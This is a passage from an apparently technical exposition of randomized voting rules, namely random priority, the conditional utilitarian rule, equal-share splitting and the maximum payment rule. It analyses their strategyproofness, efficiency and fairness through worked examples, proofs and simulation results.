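In this example, the first voter leaves at most two outcomes on the list. If there are two, the next voter who likes exactly one of them decides. All orders of the remaining voters are equally likely, so each voter who likes exactly one has the same chance of deciding.

| First voter | Outcomes left | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, d | whoever comes first of 2, 4 and 5 | c with probability 1/3, d with 2/3 |
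| 2 | d | nobody else | d for certain |
| 3 | a, b | whoever comes first of 4 and 5 | a or b with probability 1/2 each |
| 4 | a, c | whoever comes first of 1 and 3 | a or c with probability 1/2 each |
| 5 | b, d | whoever comes first of 1, 2 and 3 | b with probability 1/3, d with 2/3 |

Each row has probability 1/5, which gives the following weights:

- a: 1/5 × (1/2 + 1/2) = 1/5
- b: 1/5 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 1/6
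- c: 1/5 × (1/3 + 1/2) = 1/6
- d: 1/5 × (2/3 + 1 + 2/3) = 7/15

Of the 120 possible orders, a wins in 24, b and c in 20 each, and d in 56.

Both b and c have positive weight, so the mixture is inefficient. Moving b's 1/6 to a and c's 1/6 to d puts 11/30 on a and 19/30 on d.

| Voter | Likes | Utility under random priority | Utility after the move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | c, d | 19/30 | 19/30 |
| 2 | d | 7/15 | 19/30 |
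| 3 | a, b | 11/30 | 11/30 |
| 4 | a, c | 11/30 | 11/30 |
| 5 | b, d | 19/30 | 19/30 |

Voter 2 gains 1/6 and nobody loses.

A group that only needs a winner can draw a single order without computing these weights. Dividing time or money requires the weights, and computing them exactly becomes impractical when there are many voters.

### Why a false ballot does not help

In any fixed order, the voters before voter i narrow the outcomes to a list X. Voter i's ballot does not affect X, and the winner will come from X whatever i reports. An honest ballot narrows X to the outcomes i likes best in it, so one of those wins, and a false ballot cannot produce anything better for i.

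Under each of the n! orders, then, an honest ballot gives i an outcome at least as good as any false ballot would. So for every outcome x, an honest ballot gives i something at least as good as x in at least as many orders as a false one does. The honest mixture is therefore at least as good by stochastic dominance, as the stronger of the two versions of strategyproofness requires. The argument covers weak rankings as well as approval ballots.

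As with the draw of a single ballot, the odds of each order must not depend on what voters report. Suppose the organisers try to save time by starting with the voters who like only one outcome. In the five-voter example, voter 2 would then always come first and d would always win, leaving voter 3 with utility 0. If voter 3 falsely reported liking only a, voters 2 and 3 would be equally likely to come first, and voter 3's utility would rise to 1/2.

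The proof also covers only one voter lying at a time. Suppose voters 3 and 4, who both like a, agree to report that they like nothing else. If voter 3 does this alone, voter 3's utility falls by 1/15, because b no longer wins when voter 5 comes first. Voter 4's utility rises by 1/10, because a now wins whenever voter 3 comes first. Likewise, voter 4's false ballot lowers voter 4's utility by 1/15 and raises voter 3's by 1/10. If both keep the agreement, a wins with probability 2/5 and d with probability 3/5, and each of them has utility 2/5 instead of 11/30. Each would do better still by secretly breaking the agreement, so the agreement would need to be enforced.

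### Influence in proportion to numbers

If s of the n voters have the same favourites, one of them comes first with probability s/n, and the winner is then one of those favourites. Each member of the group therefore gets a favourite with probability at least s/n. *Fair mixing* calls this guarantee unanimous fair share when the ballots are approval ballots. If 30 of 100 club members can attend only on Tuesdays, at least 30% of the meetings are on Tuesdays on average.

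The guarantee is weaker for a group whose members have different favourites. The same argument shows only that, with probability at least s/n, the winner is a favourite of at least one member. In the five-voter example, voters 3 and 4 are two-fifths of the electorate, and the outcomes that at least one of them likes have a combined weight of 8/15. But each has utility only 11/30, less than 2/5, even though both like a.

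A group often gets more than its guaranteed minimum, because other voters' ties can be broken in its favour. Suppose three of ten voters like only a, three like only b, and four like both. If one of the four comes first, the next voter with a preference decides, and that voter is equally likely to want a or b. Each outcome therefore has weight 1/2, although only 3/10 of the voters like that outcome alone. If six voters liked only a, three liked only b and one liked both, a would have weight 2/3. Random priority thus divides the indifferent voters' shares in the same ratio as the voters who have a preference, whereas the conditional utilitarian rule would give all of those shares to the more popular outcome.

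### Which outcomes can win, and where the waste comes from

Random priority is ex post efficient, meaning that a dominated outcome never wins. Suppose y dominates x, and x wins in some order. Every voter finds y at least as good as x, so every voter who keeps x also keeps y, and y stays on the list as long as x does. But at least one voter strictly prefers y, and that voter would have struck out x on their turn because y was still on the list.

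On approval ballots the converse is also true, so every undominated outcome has positive weight. Suppose the k voters who like an undominated outcome x happen to come first in the order. After their turns, the list contains only outcomes that all k of them like. Any of these with a further supporter would dominate x, so the list contains only x and any duplicates liked by exactly the same k voters. The remaining voters like none of these, so x wins or shares an even lottery with its duplicates.

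The probability that these k voters fill the first k places is k!(n − k)!/n!, so an undominated outcome without duplicates has at least that weight. For b in the five-voter example, this lower bound is 1/10. The actual weight is higher, at 1/6, because b can also win when its two supporters don't fill the first two places, as in the order 3, 1, 2, 5, 4.

An unpopular outcome can deserve some weight. If one voter in a hundred likes only b, and nobody else likes it, its weight of 1/100 is that voter's fair share. But the weight can be wasteful when the outcome's supporters have better ways to be satisfied. Voters 3 and 5 both like b, but voter 3 also likes a, and voter 5 also likes the more popular d. If the two come early in the order, they settle on b because it suits both of them, which shuts out voter 2. The result of each draw is sensible given who came first, but the average over all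 draws is wasteful.

A mixture's efficiency depends only on which outcomes have positive weight, not on how much. Since random priority gives positive weight to every undominated outcome, *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* concludes that on approval ballots it is efficient only if every mixture of undominated outcomes is efficient. As noted earlier, that condition holds with at most four voters or at most three outcomes. It also holds if all undominated outcomes have the same number of supporters, because every mixture of them then maximises total utility.

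The waste can be large when there are many outcomes with few supporters. Suppose 100 voters belong to ten teams of ten. Each team has one outcome that all its members like and nobody else does. For every two voters from different teams, there is also an outcome that only those two like. A mixture with weight 1/10 on each team's outcome gives every voter utility 1/10.

Under random priority, the first two voters determine the outcome. With probability 9/99, or 1/11, they belong to the same team, and their team's outcome wins, pleasing ten people. Otherwise, the winner is the outcome that pleases only the two of them. The expected number of people pleased is 10/11 + 20/11, or about 2.7, so each voter's expected utility is about 0.027. Picking one of the ten team outcomes uniformly at random would give every voter 0.1, more than three times as much.

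This example is artificial, but a club that asks about every hour of the week could face a similar problem if a few times suit many members and many odd hours each suit only two or three. The more of these unpopular options the ballot includes, the more likely the first few voters are to settle on one. Removing them would help in this example, but a voter who likes only those options would then have no acceptable option left.

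Aziz and colleagues show in *Fair mixing* that the loss can be much greater in large groups. For some approval ballots, another mixture multiplies every voter's utility by a factor that grows at least as fast as n/ln n, where n is the number of voters. The worst case of the conditional utilitarian rule is much milder.

*Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* (2020) measures the loss to the worst-off voter instead, comparing the lowest utility under a rule with the highest minimum utility that any mixture could achieve. Random priority guarantees only about 2/n of that maximum, or about 2% with 100 voters. The Nash product rule, which maximises the product of voters' utilities, is efficient and has roughly the same guarantee, so the low figure is not mainly due to inefficiency.

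No strategyproof rule for approval ballots is both efficient and guaranteed to give every voter positive utility, a theorem that Aziz and colleagues use as the starting point of their 2026 paper. Random priority is strategyproof and gives every voter a utility of at least 1/n, so it must be inefficient on some ballots.

### What lower ranks do

When voters submit weak rankings, the procedure also uses their preferences among outcomes that are not their favourites. Brandl and colleagues give an example with four voters and four outcomes.

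| Voter | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | a and c tied for first, then b, then d |
| 2 | b and d tied for first, then a, then c |
| 3 | a, d, b, c |
| 4 | b, c, a, d |

If voter 3 comes first, a wins, and if voter 4 comes first, b wins. If voter 1 comes first, a and c stay on the list, and the second voter decides between them. Voters 2 and 3 both prefer a, and voter 4 prefers c, so a wins with probability 2/3 and c with probability 1/3. Similarly, if voter 2 comes first, b wins with probability 2/3 and d with probability 1/3. Averaging over the four cases gives a and b probability 5/12 each, and c and d probability 1/12 each.

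Voter 2 can therefore decide the vote by ranking a third and c last, whereas lower ranks never matter in a random dictatorship. Under random priority, a voter who submits a full ranking can still affect the result after all their favourites have been eliminated, which an approval ballot would not allow.

None of the four outcomes is dominated, but the mixture is still inefficient. Putting probability 1/2 on each of a and b is better for all four voters, for any utilities consistent with their rankings. Every voter avoids a 1/12 chance of their worst outcome. Voters 1 and 2 keep the same probability of getting a favourite, while voters 3 and 4 get their favourite with probability 1/2 instead of 5/12.

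Voters' lower ranks decide only among outcomes that the first voter ranks at the top. An outcome that no voter ranks at the top, even jointly, never wins, so random priority helps a good shared second choice no more than random dictatorship does. Such a compromise can be undominated and still have weight zero, so the theorem that every undominated outcome has positive weight does not extend from approval ballots to weak rankings.

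It may be hard to do better without losing other properties. *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) considers rules for weak rankings that are ex post efficient and satisfy only the weaker version of strategyproofness. It is an open question whether all such rules give probability only to outcomes that some voter ranks at the top.

For weak rankings, Aziz and colleagues give a simple test of whether an outcome x can win under random priority. One finds any voter who ranks x among the best outcomes still on the list, removes the outcomes that voter ranks lower, and repeats with the remaining voters. The weight of x is positive if every voter eventually gets a turn, and zero if the process stops early because no remaining voter ranks x among the best on the list.

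Any suitable voter can go first. If x wins under some order, it still wins when a voter who would keep x is moved earlier, because the move can only remove rivals sooner. In the four-voter example, the test for c starts with voter 1, the only voter with c at the top. That leaves a and c, and voter 4 then removes a, so c has positive weight.

### Why it is the usual extension of random dictatorship

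Brandl and colleagues call random priority perhaps the best-known way to extend random dictatorship to weak rankings. If every voter has a single favourite, the first voter decides the outcome, so random priority is the same as drawing a single ballot, as Gibbard's theorem requires. When voters have tied favourites, random priority still treats voters alike and remains strategyproof. It is also ex post efficient, unlike choosing uniformly at random among the drawn voter's favourites.

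Unlike random dictatorship, random priority can fail the stronger efficiency test. Brandl and colleagues prove that, with at least four voters and four outcomes, any extension of random dictatorship that treats all voters alike and all outcomes alike fails either this test or the weaker version of strategyproofness.

The procedure is especially natural for assigning rooms or school places, where people choose in random order from whatever is left. Ben Zaquen and Holzman (2026), in *The Domain of RSD Characterization by Efficiency, Symmetry, and Strategy-Proofness*, attribute its popularity there largely to ex post efficiency, strategyproofness and equal treatment of people with the same preferences. They prove that no other rule has all three properties when there are at most three people, or four people and four objects. On approval ballots, however, the conditional utilitarian rule also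 has all three.

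## When the drawn voter is indifferent: choosing the liked outcome with most support

The organisers can also break a drawn voter's tie without drawing anyone else, by choosing whichever of that voter's liked outcomes has the most support. An outcome's support is the number of voters who like it. The conditional utilitarian rule (CUT) gives each voter's 1/n share to the best-supported outcome that voter likes, splitting it evenly if several tie.

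Duddy introduced the rule in 2015, and Aziz and colleagues named it and worked out most of its properties in *Fair mixing*. It is utilitarian because it gives each voter's share to the outcome with the most support, and conditional because it considers only outcomes that voter likes.

Brandl and colleagues illustrate the idea with an online retailer that donates a small part of each purchase to a charity of the customer's choice. If one customer approves charities a and b and another approves b and c, the retailer can send both donations to b. Each then sees more money go to charities they approve of than if the two had chosen separately.

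In symbols, let Tᵢ be the set of outcomes with the most support among those that voter i likes. Then

p(x) = (1/n) × the sum of 1/|Tᵢ| over all voters i for whom x is in Tᵢ.

To run CUT as a lottery, the organisers count how many voters support each outcome, draw one ballot, and carry out the outcome on that ballot with the most support, breaking ties by lot. In the five-voter example, a, b and c have two supporters each and d has three.

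| Voter | Liked outcomes, with support | Where the 1/5 share goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c (2), d (3) | d |
| 2 | d (3) | d |
| 3 | a (2), b (2) | 1/10 to a, 1/10 to b |
| 4 | a (2), c (2) | 1/10 to a, 1/10 to c |
| 5 | b (2), d (3) | d |

The mixture is 1/5 on a, 1/10 on b, 1/10 on c and 3/5 on d. Voters 1 and 5 have utility 7/10, voter 2 has 3/5, and voters 3 and 4 have 3/10. Voters 1, 2 and 5 do better than under random priority, while voters 3 and 4 do worse, as random priority gives them 11/30. The utilities add up to 2.6, against about 2.47 under random priority.

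Both b and c still have positive weight, so the mixture is inefficient. Moving their weight to a and d would raise voter 2's utility from 3/5 to 7/10 without lowering anyone else's. This gain of 1/10 is smaller than under random priority, where the same move raises voter 2's utility by 1/6.

The remaining waste comes from counting all supporters equally. Voter 3 splits a share between a and b because each has one other supporter. But b's other supporter, voter 5, also likes d and already gets 3/5 from it, while a's other supporter, voter 4, likes nothing with more than two supporters. Similarly, voter 4 gives part of a share to c because voter 1 counts as a supporter of c, even though d already serves voter 1 well. If voters 3 and 4 both gave their whole shares to a, the mixture would be 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, which is efficient.

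### Why a false ballot does not help

A false ballot could help voter i only through i's own share or somebody else's. It can't help through i's own share, because an honest ballot already puts all of that share on outcomes i likes.

For the second, another voter j's share goes to the best-supported outcomes on j's ballot. Voter i can affect that share only by changing the support of some outcomes by one.

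Suppose i hides an outcome x that i likes, so that x loses a supporter.

- If x was not receiving any of j's share, nothing changes.
- If x was receiving all of it, i was already getting as much from j as possible.
- If x was sharing it with other outcomes, x drops out and the others divide its part. Some of that part may go to outcomes i dislikes, and none of it can go to anything better for i than x.

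Now suppose i claims to like an outcome y that i dislikes, so that y gains a supporter.

- If y was already receiving some of j's share, it now receives all of it.
- If y was one supporter short of a tie for the top, it joins the tie and takes part of the share from the outcomes already there.
- Otherwise, nothing changes.

In each case the weight on outcomes that i truly likes stays the same or falls. Any false ballot is a series of such changes, so no false ballot can help i. By the same argument, an additional approval never lowers an outcome's weight.

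The proof depends on counting every supporter as one. Voter 5 already benefits from d, so giving voter 5 less weight in the choice between a and b would reduce the waste, but voters could then try to appear to benefit less than they do.

Like random priority, CUT does not protect against several voters lying together, and under CUT their agreement is easier to keep. Suppose voters 3 and 4 agree to report that they like only a. Under random priority, each would do better by secretly breaking such an agreement. Under CUT, voter 3's false ballot does not lower voter 3's own utility, since the 1/10 that leaves b goes to a, and it raises voter 4's utility by 1/10. The same holds with the roles reversed. If both lie, each has utility 2/5 instead of 3/10, and neither gains by returning to an honest ballot. In this example the lies also remove the waste, but they leave voters 1 and 5 worse off.

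### Two choices the organisers must make

Voters who like every outcome have no effect on random priority, because they never eliminate any. Under the conditional utilitarian rule (CUT), their shares go to the outcome with the most support overall.

Suppose five people who like all four outcomes join the five-voter example. If the organisers count them, their five shares of 1/10 all go to d, raising its weight from 3/5 to 4/5, and voter 3's utility falls from 3/10 to 3/20. If the organisers leave them out, the mixture does not change. Aziz and colleagues define CUT with these voters included but note that excluding them preserves the rule's incentive and fairness properties. Moulin leaves them out in his 2024 lecture.

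A club member who ticks every time slot probably does not mean to vote for the most popular one, which is a reason to leave such ballots out. But leaving them out allows an outcome that cannot win to change the weights of the others. Suppose we add a fifth outcome that only voter 1 likes. It cannot win, because voter 1 also likes d, which other voters like too. Yet the five newcomers no longer like every outcome, so their ballots count again, and the weight of d rises back to 4/5.

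The second choice is how to treat duplicates, meaning outcomes that exactly the same voters like. Suppose the five-voter ballot lists b twice, as b and b′. If the organisers treat b and b′ as separate, voter 3 has three outcomes tied with two supporters each. Each outcome gets 1/15 of the total weight from voter 3, so b and b′ together receive 2/15 instead of 1/10. Voter 5, who likes b, gains 1/30, and voter 4, who likes a, loses 1/30. If the organisers merge duplicates before splitting the share, the second listing has no effect.

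Aziz and colleagues merge duplicate projects. Michorzewski, Peters and Skowron (*Price of Fairness in Budget Division and Probabilistic Social Choice*, 2020) divide the share among all tied projects without merging duplicates. Both versions are strategyproof. A voter can create or separate duplicates only by changing the support of one of them, and the argument above covers such changes.

Merging seems wise wherever people can propose outcomes themselves, because it removes the incentive to enter the same proposal twice. It misses copies whose supporters differ from the original's. Such a copy is harmless if its supporters are only some of the original's, because it never receives any share. But if it loses one of the original's supporters and gains a different one, it can still receive part of a tied share.

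### Total utility compared with random priority

CUT never yields a lower total utility than random priority. Under random priority, if voter i comes first, the winner is some outcome that i likes. Under CUT, voter i's share goes to the outcome with the most support among the outcomes i likes. Each voter comes first with probability 1/n, so CUT does at least as well on each of the n shares. The two rules give every voter the same utility only if all undominated outcomes have equal support.

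So random priority can never be better than CUT for some voters without being worse for others. The reverse can happen, as in an example from Aziz and colleagues where six voters choose among five outcomes.

| Outcome | Voters who like it |
|---|---|
| a | 1, 4 |
| b | 2, 5 |
| c | 3, 6 |
| d | 1, 2, 3 |
| e | 4, 5, 6 |

Every voter likes one outcome with two supporters and one with three. Under CUT, voters 1, 2 and 3 give their shares to d and the others give theirs to e, so each voter has utility 1/2. Under random priority, if voter 1 comes first, only a and d stay on the list. Voters 2 and 3 want d and voter 4 wants a, so d wins with probability 2/3 and a with probability 1/3. The other five cases are similar. Random priority therefore gives probability 1/9 to each of a, b and c and 1/3 to each of d and e, so every voter has utility 4/9, which is less than under CUT.

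CUT is also efficient whenever random priority is. It never gives weight to a dominated outcome, because any voter who likes that outcome also likes the one that dominates it, which has more support. CUT therefore mixes only undominated outcomes, and random priority, as noted earlier, is efficient only when every such mixture is efficient.

Michorzewski and colleagues point out that CUT has the highest total utility of all rules that spend each voter's share on outcomes that voter likes, since it maximises the total for each share separately. These rules include random priority and also the Nash product rule, because its mixture can always be divided into n equal shares, each spent on outcomes its voter likes.

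But a higher total is not better for everyone. Michorzewski and colleagues compare several rules on four ballots: voter 1 likes a and b, voter 2 likes a and c, voter 3 likes a and d, and voter 4 likes b, c and d. The table adds random priority and includes the egalitarian rule, which raises the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on.

| Rule | Weight on a | Weight on each of b, c, d | Utility of voters 1, 2, 3 | Utility of voter 4 | Total |
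|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUT | 3/4 | 1/12 | 5/6 | 1/4 | 2.75 |
| Nash product | 5/8 | 1/8 | 3/4 | 3/8 | 2.625 |
| Random priority | 1/2 | 1/6 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 2.5 |
| Egalitarian | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 2.4 |

With four voters, all these mixtures are efficient, so the totals differ only because the rules treat voter 4 differently. CUT gives voter 4 the individual fair share of 1/4, half of what random priority gives. CUT tends to favour voters with popular tastes. *Approximately Fair and Population Consistent Budget Division via Simple Payment Schemes* (Aziz, Lederer and colleagues, 2024) shows that its guarantees are weak even for groups that share a liked outcome.

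### How bad the waste can get

The efficiency ratio measures waste. It is 1/F, where F is the largest factor by which some other mixture would multiply every voter's utility. The ratio is 1 when no mixture improves on the rule for everyone, and 8/9 for random priority in the six-voter example.

Aziz and colleagues prove that CUT's worst ratio falls in proportion to n^(−1/3) as the number of voters n grows, while random priority's falls at least as fast as ln(n)/n. They also give a lower bound on CUT's worst ratio and an upper bound on random priority's for particular group sizes.

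| Voters | CUT's worst ratio is at least | Random priority's worst ratio is at most |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 91% | 83% |
| 12 | 82% | 64% |
| 64 | 58% | 24% |
| 1,024 | 27% | 3% |

The exact worst case of random priority was still an open question in Moulin's lecture.

In the worst cases for CUT, the mistake that voter 3 makes in the five-voter example happens on a large scale. Suppose there are 1,000 voters in two groups.

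- The 100 voters in the first group all like outcome a. Each also likes 90 of 900 "bait" outcomes, spread so that every bait outcome has 10 supporters in this group.
- Each of the 900 voters in the second group likes one bait outcome of their own, which brings its support to 11. Each also likes 10 of 900 "local" outcomes, spread so that every local outcome has 10 supporters, all in this group.

Under CUT, the first group gives its shares to a, which has 100 supporters. Each voter in the second group chooses between a bait outcome with 11 supporters and local outcomes with 10, so the share goes to the bait. The bait's 10 other supporters already benefit from a, and the voter's neighbours get nothing from that share. Voters in the first group get utility 0.19 and those in the second get 0.001. Putting 2/3 on a and dividing 1/3 evenly among the local outcomes would give the first group 0.667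 and the second about 0.0037, at least 3.5 times as much for everybody.

To prove that it cannot get much worse than this, let sᵢ be the highest support of any outcome voter i likes. Voter i's share goes to the liked outcome or outcomes with that support.

1. If an outcome has s supporters, each of them has sᵢ of at least s, so the sum of 1/sᵢ over its supporters is at most 1. For any mixture, the sum of uᵢ/sᵢ over all voters is therefore also at most 1.
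2. Let V be this sum for CUT's mixture. A mixture that multiplied every utility by F would have the sum F × V, so F can be at most 1/V.
3. Let P be the highest support of any outcome. The P supporters of such an outcome give their shares to outcomes with support P, and each of these shares adds 1/n to V. A share that goes to an outcome with smaller support s adds at least 1/n × (1/s + (s − 1)/P), because its owner has sᵢ = s and nobody's sᵢ exceeds P. The bracket is smallest at s = √P, where it equals 2/√P − 1/P.
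4. V is therefore at least P/n + (1 − P/n) × (2/√P − 1/P). This is smallest when P = n^(2/3), where it equals 1/n + 3/n^(1/3) − 3/n^(2/3).

For 1,000 voters, V is at least 0.271, so no mixture can multiply everyone's utility by more than about 3.7, and the example with a factor of 3.5 comes close to that limit.

The bad cases for random priority resemble the earlier example with ten teams of ten, where each pair of voters from different teams had its own outcome and random priority gave everyone a utility of about 0.027. CUT achieves the best possible result in that example. Each team's outcome has ten supporters and each pair's has two, so CUT gives all the shares to the teams' outcomes and every voter has utility 0.1.

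Aziz and colleagues make random priority perform as badly as possible by using a few large teams and adding an outcome for every small set of voters. With two teams of 512 and an outcome for every set of ten voters, the first ten voters in the order almost always settle on an outcome that pleases only them. The expected number of people pleased is about 11, compared with 512 if either team's outcome wins. But the ballot would have to list more than 10²³ outcomes, so the 3% in the table has little bearing on any vote that could be held. The bad example for CUT needs 1,801 outcomes for 1,000 voters, which is large but not absurd.

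When there are few outcomes, CUT can lose only a limited share of total utility, however many voters there are. Michorzewski and colleagues prove that with m outcomes, CUT's total utility is at least 2/√m − 2/m of the highest total that any mixture could reach. With ten outcomes, this is 43%, so no other mixture can multiply everyone's utility by more than about 2.3, because the total would rise by at least the same factor.

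No rule that gives every voter utility of at least 1/n can guarantee more than 2/√m of the highest possible total utility. Suppose nine voters like only a, and each of 81 others likes only a private outcome of their own. Every private outcome must then have a weight of at least 1/90, which leaves at most 1/10 for a. The total utility is at most 1.8, whereas choosing a for certain would give 9. The loss comes from giving everyone a fair share, and handling ties differently could not reduce it, because each voter likes only one outcome.

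### What happens on random ballots

Worst cases are rare, so Aziz and colleagues also tested the rules on random ballots. They used 3, 5, 7, 10, 15 or 20 voters and the same range of outcomes, and generated 100 sets of ballots for every combination. The ballots followed "impartial culture", a standard model in which voters' tastes are unrelated. They then divided each rule's total utility by the highest possible total. For random priority they stopped at ten voters because the exact weights took too long to compute. The results below are for ten voters and ten outcomes.

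| Rule | Average share of the highest total | Lowest share in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| CUT | 0.959 | 0.860 |
| Nash product | 0.909 | 0.784 |
| Random priority | 0.897 | 0.812 |
| Egalitarian | 0.764 | 0.425 |

These figures give a lower bound on the efficiency ratio. CUT's lowest share of 0.860 means that in none of the 100 draws could another mixture have improved everyone's utility by more than about 16%. The figures do not measure waste directly, because a rule can also fall short by giving more to voters with unpopular tastes. This explains the whole shortfall of the Nash product rule and the egalitarian rule, which are always efficient. It also explains some of CUT's shortfall, so CUT's actual waste may be much smaller than 4%.

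CUT's lead over random priority grows with the number of outcomes. With ten voters, CUT's average rises from 0.919 for three outcomes to 0.965 for twenty, while random priority stays between 0.88 and 0.90. With three voters, however, random priority averaged slightly more than CUT for three, five, seven and ten outcomes, and the largest gap was 0.948 against 0.933 with three outcomes. This is impossible on the same ballots, because CUT's total is never lower, so the two rules were presumably tested on different random draws. Differences of a point or two may therefore be noise, but the six-point difference in the table probably isn't.

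Michorzewski and colleagues ran larger simulations that left out random priority, with up to 1,000 voters and 500 draws per setting. The most informative of their three models places voters and outcomes at random points in a square and has each voter approve some number of the nearest outcomes. With 1,000 voters and ten outcomes, CUT averaged 0.92 of the highest total, and its lowest result in the 500 draws was 0.73. The Nash product rule averaged 0.86 and the egalitarian rule 0.72. Splitting each voter's share evenly among the outcomes that voter likes averaged 0.76, so giving the share to the liked outcomes with most support makes a large difference.

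In a second model, where voters' tastes cluster around three reference rankings, CUT averaged 0.97 and the Nash product rule 0.91. Under impartial culture, every rule scored at least 0.97, but this is a weak test because when 1,000 voters approve outcomes independently, all outcomes get nearly the same support, so the score hardly depends on which one a rule selects.

CUT did better on average than the Nash product rule and the egalitarian rule in all three models, and it did clearly better than random priority when there were more than a few voters. Neither study used real ballots.

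### Why the rule needs approval ballots

Random priority also works with weak rankings, but CUT does not. Suppose the organisers collect rankings and assume each voter likes only their top-ranked outcomes. Voter 1 ranks a first, b second and c last, with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0. Voter 2 ranks b and c joint first and a last.

If both voters are honest, each outcome has one supporter. Voter 1's share goes to a, and voter 2's is split evenly between b and c. Voter 1's expected utility is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.725. If voter 1 instead claims that a and b are tied for first, b has two supporters and receives both shares, which raises voter 1's utility to 0.9.

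The proof of strategyproofness fails here because it assumes that voter 1 gets no value from outcomes outside their top set. Voter 1 prefers b to c, so they gain by claiming to like b, which moves voter 2's share from c to b.

In this example the lie helps voter 1 only if b is worth more than 2/3 to them, since it gives up the half chance of a. With two more voters who like only a, the lie helps however much b is worth, as long as voter 1 prefers b to c. If everyone is honest, a has weight 3/4, and b and c have 1/8 each. If voter 1 claims to like b as well, a still has the most support, so voter 1's share stays on a. But b now has more support than c, so voter 2's whole share goes to b. The mixture becomes 3/4 on a and 1/4 on b, which stochastically dominates the honest mixture for voter 1. CUT therefore fails even the weaker version of strategyproofness on rankings.

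CUT can also select dominated outcomes. Suppose voter 1 ranks x and y joint first, and voter 2 ranks z first, y second and x third. Both x and y have one supporter, so x receives half of voter 1's share, although y is as good for voter 1 and better for voter 2. Under random priority, voter 2 would break the tie in favour of y. CUT treats x and y equally because it ignores lower ranks.

Collecting approval ballots does not solve the problem if voters' real preferences have more than two levels. A voter with utilities 1, 0.9 and 0 for a, b and c could honestly approve either a alone or both a and b, and which ballot is better depends on the other voters. If the only other voter approves b and c, approving both a and b gives an expected utility of 0.9, compared with 0.725 for approving a alone. If the other voter approves only c, approving a alone is better, giving 0.5 rather than 0.475. Random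 priority on approval ballots has the same difficulty, but organisers can ask for rankings instead. In the first example, honest rankings would give a and b probability 1/2 each under random priority, for an expected utility of 0.95, and the voter would have no reason to lie.

CUT is therefore best suited to decisions where each outcome either works for a voter or does not, such as choosing meeting times that people can or cannot attend.

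## Other ways to spend each voter's share

The conditional utilitarian rule (CUT) is one of several rules for spending a voter's 1/n share. The simplest uses only that voter's ballot. Unlike CUT, several others take into account how well each voter is already doing, which removes the waste that CUT leaves in the five-voter example. Most of these rules use approval ballots, but the maximal recursive rule also works with weak rankings.

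### Splitting the share evenly

Under uncoordinated equal shares, a voter who likes k outcomes gives each of them 1/k of their share. To run the rule as a lottery, the organisers draw a ballot and pick one of its liked outcomes at random.

In the five-voter example, voter 2 gives 1/5 to d, and each of the others gives 1/10 to each of two outcomes. The resulting mixture puts 1/5 on each of a, b and c, and 2/5 on d. Moving b's weight to a and c's weight to d would raise voter 2's utility from 2/5 to 3/5 without lowering anyone else's utility. This gain is larger than the one available under random priority or CUT.

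The rule is strategyproof because no share depends on anyone else's ballot, and an honest ballot puts a voter's whole share on outcomes that voter likes. But voters lose nothing by naming only some of their liked outcomes, and this can help others. If voter 3 names only a, voter 3's utility stays at 2/5 and voter 4's rises from 2/5 to 1/2. If voter 4 does the same, both have 1/2, but the voters have to coordinate this themselves.

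Without coordination, the waste can be severe. Aziz and colleagues describe voters who all like one outcome x, while each also likes some outcomes that nobody else does. With ten voters and nine such private outcomes each, x gets only 1/10 of the weight and every voter has utility 0.19. CUT would put all the weight on x and give everyone utility 1. Uncoordinated spending also guarantees the worst-off voter little. *Price of Fairness in Budget Division for Egalitarian Social Welfare* puts this guarantee at about 1/n of the highest minimum utility that any mixture could achieve, half of what random priority guarantees.

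The rule's advantages are that it is easy to explain and behaves predictably when electorates merge. If two districts vote separately and then pool their ballots, each outcome's pooled weight is the population-weighted average of its two district weights. Under CUT, pooling can change the weights even when both districts have the same result. In an example from Aziz and colleagues, CUT gives a 60%, b 30% and c 10% in each of two ten-voter districts, but gives b only 25% and c 15% when the ballots are pooled. This happens because pooling makes c more popular than b, so the share of one voter who likes both moves from b to c.

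Aziz and colleagues prove that no rule can both keep every outcome's pooled weight between its two district weights and give all the weight to an outcome when it is the only one everybody likes. Suppose four voters like {a, b}, {a, b′}, {a′, b} and {a′, b′}, respectively. If the first two voters form one district and the last two form another, a gets all the weight in the first district and a′ in the second, so b and b′ must have pooled weight zero. If instead the first and third voters form one district and the second and fourth form another, b gets all the weight in the first district and b′ in the second, so a and a′ must also have pooled weight zero, which leaves no outcome with any weight.

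### Paying for the largest group first

The maximum payment rule takes account of who has already spent their share.

1. For each outcome, the organisers count the supporters who have not yet spent their shares.
2. The outcome with the highest count receives the whole share of each of those supporters.
3. The organisers repeat this with the remaining voters until everyone has spent their share.

Pietro Speroni di Fenizio and Daniele Gewurz proposed the method in 2019 for turning approval ballots into votes for political parties.

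In the five-voter example, d has three supporters, so voters 1, 2 and 5 give it their shares. Voters 3 and 4 remain. Both like a, but only one of them likes b and only one likes c, so a receives both shares. The mixture is 2/5 on a and 3/5 on d, which is efficient. Unlike CUT, the rule stops counting voter 5 as a supporter of b once that voter's share has gone to d.

The rule is still not always efficient. In an example by Aziz and colleagues, there are seven voters: one likes a, b and c, two like a and b, two like a and c, one likes b and d, and one likes c and d. The rule spends the first five voters' shares on a, then the last two voters' shares on d. Every voter likes exactly one of a and d. Every voter also likes exactly one of b and c, except the first, who likes both. Moving 2/7 from a and 2/7 from d to b and c in equal parts would therefore raise the first voter's utility from 5/7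 to 1 and leave everyone else's unchanged.

Waste can be greater in larger examples. Aziz and colleagues construct ballots on which another mixture multiplies every voter's utility by a factor proportional to the logarithm of n. Their construction needs 5,120 voters and 1,535 outcomes to reach a factor of 5. With ten outcomes the factor is at most about 2.3, the same limit as for CUT, so they expect severe waste to be rare in practice.

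Breaking ties in favour of the outcome with more supporters overall prevents the rule from choosing dominated outcomes. Suppose voters 1 and 2 like a, voter 3 likes a and y, and voter 4 likes x and y. After the first three give their shares to a, x and y each have one remaining supporter, voter 4. An alphabetical tie-break would choose x, although y is just as good for voter 4 and better for voter 3.

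### Raising the multipliers of voters who have not spent

The fair utilitarian rule also lets voters spend their shares in turn, but it keeps counting voters who have already spent theirs. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Stong described it in 2002, and Brandl and colleagues later rediscovered it. Each voter has a multiplier, which starts at 1, and an outcome's score is the sum of its supporters' multipliers.

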